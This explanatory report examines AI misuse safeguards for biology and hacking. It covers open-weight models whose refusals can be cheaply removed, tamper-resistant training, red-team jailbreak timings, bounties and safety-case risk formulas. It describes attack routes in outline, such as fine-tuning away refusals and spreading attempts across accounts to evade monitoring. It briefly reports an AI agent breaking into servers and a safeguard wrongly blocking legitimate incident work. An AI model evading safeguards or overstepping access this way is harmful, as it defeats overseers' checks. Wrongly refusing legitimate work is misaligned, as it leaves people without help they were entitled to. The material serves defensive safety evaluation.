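With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore began to require that all traffic, including from business customers, be stored for 30 days. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it, because even a careful developer can have data stolen or receive a legal demand for it. A drug company's prompts may contain unpublished compounds, and a hospital's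 may contain patient records.

Customers objected to data retention, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists it among the complaints the company tried to address in that release. Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would automatically monitor conversations that stay in the customer's own systems. This could detect a suspicious series of requests within one company without giving Anthropic a stored copy, but it would probably be less useful for linking that company's users to accounts elsewhere. Until the system is available, Anthropic lets eligible customers of its cybersecurity programme keep an existing zero-retention agreement for Mythos 5.2. It mentions no such exception for life scientists.

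Passing OpenAI's vetting for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself give a customer zero data retention, and the privacy terms for large enterprises do not automatically apply to academic laboratories. OpenAI advises researchers to confirm the rules before adding data.

Thirty days is also a short time to keep conversations, given the threat developers describe. OpenAI expects an attacker to need help over weeks or months, so the earliest conversations could be deleted before later ones arouse suspicion. A developer could keep a record of flags for longer than the conversations, which would preserve the pattern of flagged activity while exposing less of what people wrote. Reviewers could then see that the classifier had flagged an account months earlier, but they could no longer check whether the flag was correct.

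## Models whose weights are public

Vetting, monitoring and bans work only while the developer runs the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy on their own hardware, and the developer can't see their prompts or cut off their access. The developer also can't fix flaws in copies that people already have.

| Safeguard layer | What happens to it in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Still works until someone trains the model on the missing text or gives it the documents |
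| Refusal training | Users can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers | Work only if the person running the model installs them |
| Vetting and account monitoring | Disappear, because there are no accounts |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. An attacker may not need to do this, because other people share versions without safeguards. In autumn 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising such versions, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

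That figure comes from the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. In their released form, open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, but every version without safeguards failed. One of Meta's smaller models fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 without them. The benchmark covers terrorism in general and measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer.

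Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, since the largest models need expensive hardware. A host can run classifiers and monitor accounts just as a developer can, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* suggests that safety obligations should extend to these companies. Such safeguards could stop novices who lack the skill or equipment to run a large model themselves, but someone who has both can run one without a host.

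Public weights can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, where the developer's controls make such flaws harder to find.

### How capable open models are in biology

Steph Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models for biological risk in 2026. Guerra said in an interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thinks many capable actors could obtain a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals.

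Guerra did not name the models in the interview or give scores or costs, so "quite comparable" could mean that the open models matched the best closed models of 2026, or that they came close to somewhat older ones. The difference matters because Anthropic is far less confident about its current models than about those it released in 2025.

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and placed it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. The difficulty of removing refusals matters little for models that refuse so few requests, such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused very little on BioTIER.

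None of this measures how far an attacker would get. Guerra says the risk is really hard to test from end to end, so researchers rely on snapshots. Crimson Flare's report on uncensored models does not establish that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with AI alone, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : des terroristes pourraient développer des armes chimiques et biologiques* (2026). The evidence on uplift from hosted models also applies to models with public weights, but nobody can reduce the uplift from these after release.

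### Testing the worst case before release

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated misuse by counting how many unsafe prompts the released model refuses. This is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker will use an altered version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues therefore made the model as dangerous as they could and measured the result.

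They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The test had three parts:

1. The researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it further on biology and on using a web browser, which had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work.
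3. They compared the altered model with human experts, with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse.

The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Experts scored about 20%, and the altered model beat them. Testing only the released version would have made the model look perfectly safe on these questions. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

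The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold. In separate tests with SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, and that conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

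"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open models that were not fine-tuned, so it probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. It may also underestimate what gpt-oss itself could do, because the fine-tuning used fairly little data and simple tools, and did not include the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

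Other developers could adopt the same procedure, as could a government institute with access to the weights before release. A small company might struggle to pay for the full procedure, but it could still remove the model's refusals and measure the capabilities that remain, which would correct the largest error in a test of the released version.

Comparison with rivals has become a worse standard for judging new releases. In April 2026, SecureBio found that pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on its fixed biology questions, so a model no better than o3 is now well behind the frontier. Open-weight rivals have also improved, which makes it easier for developers to claim that a new model adds little. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the best one before it, each looks unimportant, but together they raise the available capability by 30 points. Wallace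 and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### What other developers disclose

Few developers use tests suited to open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four approaches to evaluating the particular risks of public weights and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The review covered only evaluation, so a developer that met none could still have filtered dangerous biology out of its training data.

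The most useful evidence on Chinese models comes from outside testers. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. CNAS (2026) describes the safeguards on Chinese models as "consistently weak", and SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 supports that description for biology. The CNAS and SaferAI findings both describe how the models behave, so they don't show whether the developers measured biological risk and accepted it or never measured it.

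The French developer Mistral offers a classifier called Shieldstral, which did badly in LatchBio's biology test. Even a good classifier would protect only the copies of a model whose operators chose to use it.

### The time that safeguards on closed models buy

If an open-weight model will soon match a closed one, safeguards on the closed model only delay access to its abilities. Some writers on AI policy call this delay an adaptation buffer, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

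Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in May. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would keep the ability from attackers for four months. If a universal jailbreak became widely known in February, the safeguards would delay attackers by only one month. If the safeguards already hold until May, strengthening them would not lengthen the delay.

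Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months since January 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap on 70 cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. Both gaps were narrower than those the institute had measured in 2025.

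The gap may be wider for the newest models. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and says it still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking tasks. For biology, the closest available figure is SaferAI's "few months", which concerns a single model.

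These figures make it likely that open-weight models have caught up with some models that developers decided to safeguard. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025. Even if open-weight models trailed by a full year in biology, they would have reached that level by July 2026. Anthropic released the heavily restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, and a four-month gap would put an equivalent open-weight model in October. The October date is much less certain because Kimi K3 appears to be far behind in cybersecurity.

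In August, RAND (2026) proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including wider screening of orders for biological materials and faster responses to outbreaks, but cautioned that some would take years to build, test and put in place. The buffer of a few months is therefore most useful for work that is already under way.

When a new closed model can do things that open-weight models can't, its safeguards can limit access to those abilities until open-weight models catch up. Once an open-weight model can give a novice most of the help they need to make a known weapon (CB-1), safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT offer little practical protection, as SecureBio argues. Safeguards on the newest closed model would remain more useful against expert teams working on novel weapons (CB-2), because those teams may want the abilities that only that model has.

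### Training that resists tampering

The buffer would matter less if open-weight models could keep their safeguards when people modify them. Researchers have tried to train models to do this. In one well-known method, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack recovers less of the dangerous ability.

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps before a harmful ability returns. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, refusal training fails within a few steps and TAR withstands hundreds. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, withstood up to 10,000 steps.

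Training a model for hundreds of steps costs little more than training it for a few. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that 10,000 steps cost about $50, so 500 steps would cost about $2.50. For a model a hundred times larger, 500 steps would cost about $250 if the price rose in proportion to size. Other tasks, such as finding suitable training text and learning how to use it, may be more of an obstacle to an attacker.

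Those obstacles may also shrink. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model, but an AI agent could do much of the engineering for them. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that resistance would then be mostly a matter of how much money an attacker has to spend.

A count of fine-tuning steps also misses attacks that involve no fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), researchers defeated tamper-resistant safeguards with a simpler attack. It worked because the safeguards had suppressed the harmful knowledge without removing it. The researchers also developed an extra training stage that made both this attack and fine-tuning succeed less often. They advise developers to test against both, since an attacker will probably try the easier one first.

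Removing the knowledge itself avoids that weakness, but a model can still read dangerous information in a document that the user supplies. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses this problem. It is less clear how much a filtered model would help an attacker on a long project. Human experts are better than other people at searching the web for answers in their own field, so a model that knows little virology might be bad at finding the right papers. Nobody appears to have tested this directly in large models. If this is true, filtering would still slow down an attacker who gives the model web access.

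Guerra doubts that fully tamper-resistant safeguards will ever exist, and points out that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too. But the developer of a closed model can respond to a successful attack, while the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate every attack before release.

### The dispute over release

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in their letter but argued that public weights increase transparency, help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and give defenders tools as strong as the attackers'.

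After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation because Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack. Reported difficulties at the CDC during the hantavirus outbreak suggest that biologists can have the same problem. A laboratory that runs its own model doesn't need a developer's approval to study a virus, can keep unpublished data on site, and won't lose access if a government changes its export rules.

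Dario Amodei of Anthropic disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones.

The companies' argument that open weights help defenders is more convincing for software than for biology. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a program can often fix it and distribute the repair within days. A scientist who uses an open-weight model to identify a dangerous feature of a virus can't distribute a vaccine that quickly, so giving attackers and defenders the same model may still favour the attackers.

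The main argument for waiting to publish a model's weights is that a developer can publish them later but can never take them back. This is a strong reason for caution when nobody can measure well how much the model would help someone cause biological harm. The argument is weaker once another company has published an equally capable model, because withholding a second one then protects very little.

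*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models had that ability. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by the paper's count. The estimate equals one additional pandemic of that size every 300 years. It is the author's personal judgement, which no experiment supports, and a threefold change in the assumed probability would change the estimate threefold.

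The same author thinks open-weight models could reduce other, larger dangers from AI by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Someone could therefore accept the estimate of 100,000 deaths and still be unsure whether release is harmful overall.

In 2024, a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if their capabilities grew. Sophie's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out four levels of possible US intervention, most of which would apply only if the government found the risk unacceptable. CNAS goes much further and wants the United States to take direct action to weaken China's AI developers, though it is concerned about America's technological lead as well as misuse.

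A restriction that applied only in the United States would do little about Chinese models that people everywhere can already download. RAND finds that several of its nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. *Beyond the Binary* rejects the choice between fully open and fully closed models. *ABC-Bench* supports one alternative, in which developers leave the most dangerous abilities out of widely available models and give accredited researchers separate access. This would preserve most of the benefits of open weights, but developers would have to remove one ability cleanly, which they have so far done only in models much smaller than the leading ones.

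## Testing the safeguards with people trying to break them

Most of the tests above examined a single safeguard layer. OpenAI attacked GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers switched off, and Anthropic's bounties compared classifier designs. Someone who misuses a chatbot faces all its safeguards together, including staff who can close the account. Testing the whole system can also reveal gaps that a test of one layer would miss, such as a product setting that lets some text bypass the filters.

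### Designing the test

The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a general procedure for developers. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides it into five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the protections working as attacks change.
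3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards work, for instance from red-teaming and fixed sets of test prompts. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or review it.
4. It plans when to test again, because new jailbreaks may defeat safeguards that held at launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its original claim, and shares the argument with outsiders who can criticise it.

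A developer can easily make the original claim too vague to test. "The safeguards prevent help with biological weapons" does not define what would count as a failure or when testing should stop. To give an invented example, a testable claim might be that a science graduate with no jailbreaking experience, working for a month through ordinary accounts, cannot get detailed answers to more than two of ten key questions. This version specifies the attacker's skill, time and access, the questions and the pass mark, and changing any of them could change the result.

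Testers who can see why a filter blocked them will find flaws much faster, which helps a developer fix those flaws. But their speed is a poor guide to how long an ordinary user would need. A developer that wants both to fix flaws and to estimate that time has to run some tests with special access and others under realistic conditions.

Graders can check whether the model complied, whether its answer was correct, or whether the intended attacker could have used it. Compliance is the easiest to check but the least informative about harm. Under the fairly simple standard for outside testers in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a jailbreak counted as universal if it produced forbidden content on several examples, judged against written guides for biology and cybersecurity.

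Fixed sets of prompts are useful because a developer can rerun them after every change. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult biology set. It caught 87.7% when checking the prompts and 89.7% when checking the answers. If the overall figure counts cases caught at either stage, the system would have missed about 1.3% of cases had the two stages failed independently (0.123 × 0.103). It missed 5.2%, so cases that got past one check probably tended to get past the other.

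A fixed test set can't adapt to the defence as an attacker would, so developers also use automated attacks and hire people to try to break the safeguards. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated attacks for GPT-5.6.

### How long experts needed

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The institute measures the strength of a system's safeguards by how long its experts take to find such a jailbreak. Davies (2025) gives more of these times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute.

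| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both tested on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers, tested on biology | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, tested on different topics | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biology) |

In the six-month comparison, a publicly known attack worked on the older system, while the expert had to invent a jailbreak for the newer one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The roughly fortyfold difference is good evidence that some developers have made biological misuse much harder, but weaker evidence of progress across the industry, because it compares only two systems, which the institute does not name. Recent models from different developers differ about tenfold, so part of the gap could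 reflect who made the two systems.

Davies says that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. The experts who broke the newer system may therefore have been more skilled than those who broke the older one. If so, the fortyfold figure understates how much stronger the newer defence was.

The differences between developers come mainly from how much work each company puts into its safeguards and which products get the strongest ones. The differences between topics exist partly because developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, only for biology. Protection was uneven even within a topic, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

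According to the written summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The difference is probably larger for a determined attacker, who can remove an open model's refusals altogether.

More capable models were not much harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that differences in scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The contest covered attacks on AI agents across many kinds of harm, so the exact figure may not apply to biology. The overall finding is consistent with OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Luna, which resisted far more biology attacks than the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

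Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attacker's skill. Seven hours is also less than a working day, which would hardly deter a skilled person planning a months-long project. The timings also include the search for a jailbreak, which only one person has to complete. If that person publishes the method, then until the developer blocks it, everyone else may need only minutes, as the expert did with the older system.

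### Fixing what testers find

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated testing of biological misuse safeguards in unusual detail. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

The testers had help that no real attacker would get. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It also turned off account bans, so the testers could keep trying after being flagged repeatedly. The institute's terms class account bans as an access safeguard, and they might have stopped an ordinary user early on, so this was mainly a test of system safeguards.

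The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by retraining parts of its classifiers, correcting how it enforced its policies, and changing product settings that had let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI found tests of the complete product especially useful for discovering faulty settings.

The institute concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks near the end, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they set off many flags while developing them. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker doing the same and led to a ban. That inference is reasonable for an attacker with one account, but less convincing for a group that spreads its attempts over many accounts or buys access through a reseller. OpenAI does not say how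 many flags the testers triggered.

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that expert testers could get past the model's own refusals if they kept trying, but that its classifier identified the important biology jailbreaks. The version released to the public blocked all the serious jailbreaks OpenAI had verified. For GPT-5.6, four private organisations tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

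The GPT-5.5 result is evidence that one layer can stop attacks that defeat another. But a developer that fixes every known flaw can always report that its product blocks every known attack. The number of undiscovered flaws matters more, and a developer with several test teams could estimate it.

Suppose Team A finds eight universal jailbreaks and Team B, working separately, finds six, including two of Team A's eight. Team B has then found a quarter of Team A's jailbreaks. If it has also found a quarter of all the jailbreaks that exist, there are about 24. The two teams have found 12 between them, so about 12 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. For jailbreaks, it would probably give too low a number, since both teams are likely to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones. OpenAI's account of the four organisations' work does not include the overlap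 between their findings.

A good retest would repeat the original attack, let the attackers adapt it, and check whether the fix blocks more harmless requests. It also has to use the version that the public will get. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI changed them, but the institute could not verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

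Government tests of 2026 models have revealed much less about biology safeguards than about cybersecurity ones. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but the ones OpenAI describes in the system cards were for hacking. Those results can't be used to judge the biology safeguards, because Davies's team needed about 30 times as long to jailbreak one model on biology as on other topics.

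CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured GPT-5.5's biology capability, not its safeguards. It tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security and found no broad increase in capability over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. SecureBio tested the same model with its filters off and did not systematically check how well it resisted jailbreaks. The UK institute's published biology timings date from 2025, before GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra existed.

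### OpenAI's biology bounties

A bounty can attract people a developer would not have thought to hire. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer all ten using several jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set similar terms. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Applications opened on 23 April, and OpenAI chose participants from a vetted list and from new applicants. They had to attack the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, and sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they found.

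A challenge is harder to win when it has more questions. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would work on all five questions about 33% of the time, but on all ten only about 11% of the time. If the questions were equally difficult, GPT-5.5's five-question bounty would have been easier to win than GPT-5's ten-question bounty, so the two outcomes could not be compared directly.

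On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme, added GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both models. Testing of GPT-5.5 was due to end on 27 July. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won. It was still offering the main reward for GPT-5.5 two and a half months after applications opened, which is weak evidence that nobody had met the full terms by then. The confidentiality agreement bars participants from publishing their own results.

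Real attackers might also succeed even if no one claimed the reward, because they could use a different prompt for each question, carry on a long conversation, and put up with a few flags. A result from Codex Desktop might not apply to ChatGPT either, since the UK institute had found flaws in the settings of particular products. A winning prompt would show only that the safeguards failed, and OpenAI would still have to work out whether the answers were good enough to help anyone.

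If a bounty pays the full reward only to the first winner, people who suspect that others are close may not think the work worthwhile. Vetting keeps people with bad intentions away from the test questions, but it also excludes skilled amateurs without credentials, some of whom publish jailbreaks for fun.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic reported much more testing for Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. However, the statement defines a universal jailbreak as one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, so this result does not show how well the biology safeguards held up.

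Some risk would remain even if testers found no universal jailbreak for a system's biology safeguards. Suppose they searched for 3,000 hours. If people find jailbreaks independently and at a constant rate, the testers could be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours (three divided by the number of hours). At that rate, an equally skilled attacker would still have about an 18% chance of finding one in 200 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 hours of testing would be too few to show that.

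Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of a reported failure in its safeguards, though not in biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

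Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the original report, but the dispute still shows that developers and governments badly need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

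Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The partners wrote these criteria with hacking in mind, but they would be useful in biology too. A jailbreak that made every chatbot repeat a textbook fact would spread easily, but it would give an attacker nothing they couldn't find in a library. One that worked only on the strongest model and took weeks to develop could be more serious if it gave the attacker steady, expert help.

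### Why other testers get through so quickly

Other public accounts make the safeguards look much weaker. Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other major chatbots within five turns of conversation, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

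In April 2026, the New York Times reported on biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. Several widely available chatbots had given them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's summary. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot gave him further steps in an attack plan without being asked. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the Times. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, described chatbots that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning.

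All these results could be true, because the testers counted different things as success.

| Testers | What they were looking for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | One method that works across harmful biology requests | Found for every system tested, in 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
| Participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | One prompt that answers five biology questions without triggering moderation | No outcome announced |
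| Fable 5's testers, according to Anthropic | One method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities | None found in thousands of hours |
| Cisco, according to Digital Trends | Potentially dangerous answers | Obtained within five turns |
| Relman and Esvelt, according to SFist | Answers that an expert considers dangerous | Obtained from several chatbots |

The UK institute's seven hours include the failed attempts that came before a working jailbreak, while Cisco's five turns are the length of a conversation that succeeded, so a jailbreak that took a week to develop might need only five messages to use.

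Getting one harmful answer is also much easier than getting a particular set of them. Suppose each harmful question has an independent 2% chance of being answered. A tester who tries 200 different questions has about a 98% chance of getting at least one answer. The chance of getting answers to all five questions in a set chosen in advance, with one attempt at each, is about three in a billion. A journalist could therefore find a failure in an afternoon even if nobody had won the system's bounty.

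Testers may also disagree about which answers are dangerous. Developers allow general explanations of many dual-use subjects, and an expert may find some of these alarming. If the developer's rules permitted the answer, its classifiers worked as intended and the expert's objection is to the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Times that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. That reply doesn't fully address Relman's concern, because a chatbot that raises points the user had not considered is doing some of the planning.

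The products probably differed as well. Neither Digital Trends nor SFist reports which versions the testers used, and a company's older or cheaper models may lack its best safeguards. Digital Trends also leaves out Cisco's questions, its grading method and how often the attempts failed, so "within five turns" could describe a reliable method or the best result from many conversations.

Unlike most automated tests, Relman and Esvelt can judge whether an answer makes scientific sense. But their accounts are a few striking examples from people who already knew a great deal. A novice might not have asked the same opening questions or recognised which parts of the answers were wrong. The accounts are good evidence that some safeguards in use at the time let through material they should have blocked, but not of how often this happens.

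### What a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

A jailbroken model may answer less accurately than one without safeguards. In the tests that led Anthropic to build its exchange classifier, one attack eliminated about 85% of Claude Opus 4's advantage over guessing on difficult science questions, and another eliminated about half.

An attacker who knew both methods would use the one that reduced the model's accuracy less. The UK institute says its universal jailbreaks reliably extract information about as accurate as what a similarly capable model gives without safeguards. In cybersecurity, OpenAI found that one universal jailbreak lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark only from 83.6% to 83.0% with blocking switched off. Because the loss of accuracy depends on the jailbreak, a developer can't count on it as a safeguard.

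Testers can measure how much a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy by using it on a hard public science test, which requires no dangerous questions. The result is only a rough guide to biological misuse, because one wrong quantity could ruin a long experiment. Such an error would hinder a novice more than an expert, who might notice it and ask again.

Even an accurate answer may not provide uplift. The UK institute warns, alongside its timings, that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it. The Active Site laboratory trial switched the safety classifiers off, which gave novices something close to a perfect jailbreak from the first day, without extra effort or loss of accuracy. They still completed the core tasks no more often than novices who used only the internet.

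The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, but it suggests that how much a jailbreak matters depends heavily on the underlying model and the user. SecureBio, for example, considered GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical risk, and was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

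## Estimating the risk that remains

A developer that knows its testers needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak may still not know whether its model is safe enough to release. It also needs a rough idea of how many people would try to make a weapon, how long they would persist, how much the model would raise their chances of success, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Red-teaming does not provide those figures, so the developer has to combine its test results with outside estimates, some of which are little better than informed guesses.

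### From red-teaming to expected harm

A safety case sets out this reasoning so that other people can check it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for monitored ChatGPT accounts therefore doesn't cover the same model when a business customer uses it under an agreement that OpenAI will store no data.

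The paper calls an argument based on a model's lack of ability an "inability case" and one based on protective measures a "control case". For its strongest models, Anthropic now needs an inability case for CB-2 and a control case for CB-1.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for an imaginary developer. They consider only novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that its model adds less than some threshold *T* of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year. The argument has five steps:

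1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask on the way to an attack.
2. Red-teamers try to get these requests answered by the protected model. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The result for each red-teamer is a curve of requests answered against time spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the red-teamers, because they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.
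4. Specialists estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it. They also estimate how long novices would keep trying.
5. The developer uses the red-team curves to work out how far the safeguards slow a novice down, and converts the delay into expected harm.

The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average harm from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting a time *t* succeeds, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers persist. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Step 5 changes only *p(t)*:

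p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker with the unprotected model makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r/Q* days. With the protected model, getting the same *r* answers takes another *E(r)* days, spent evading safeguards. The developer estimates the harm expected with this delay, then subtracts the harm it would expect if it had not released the model, which leaves the harm the model itself adds.

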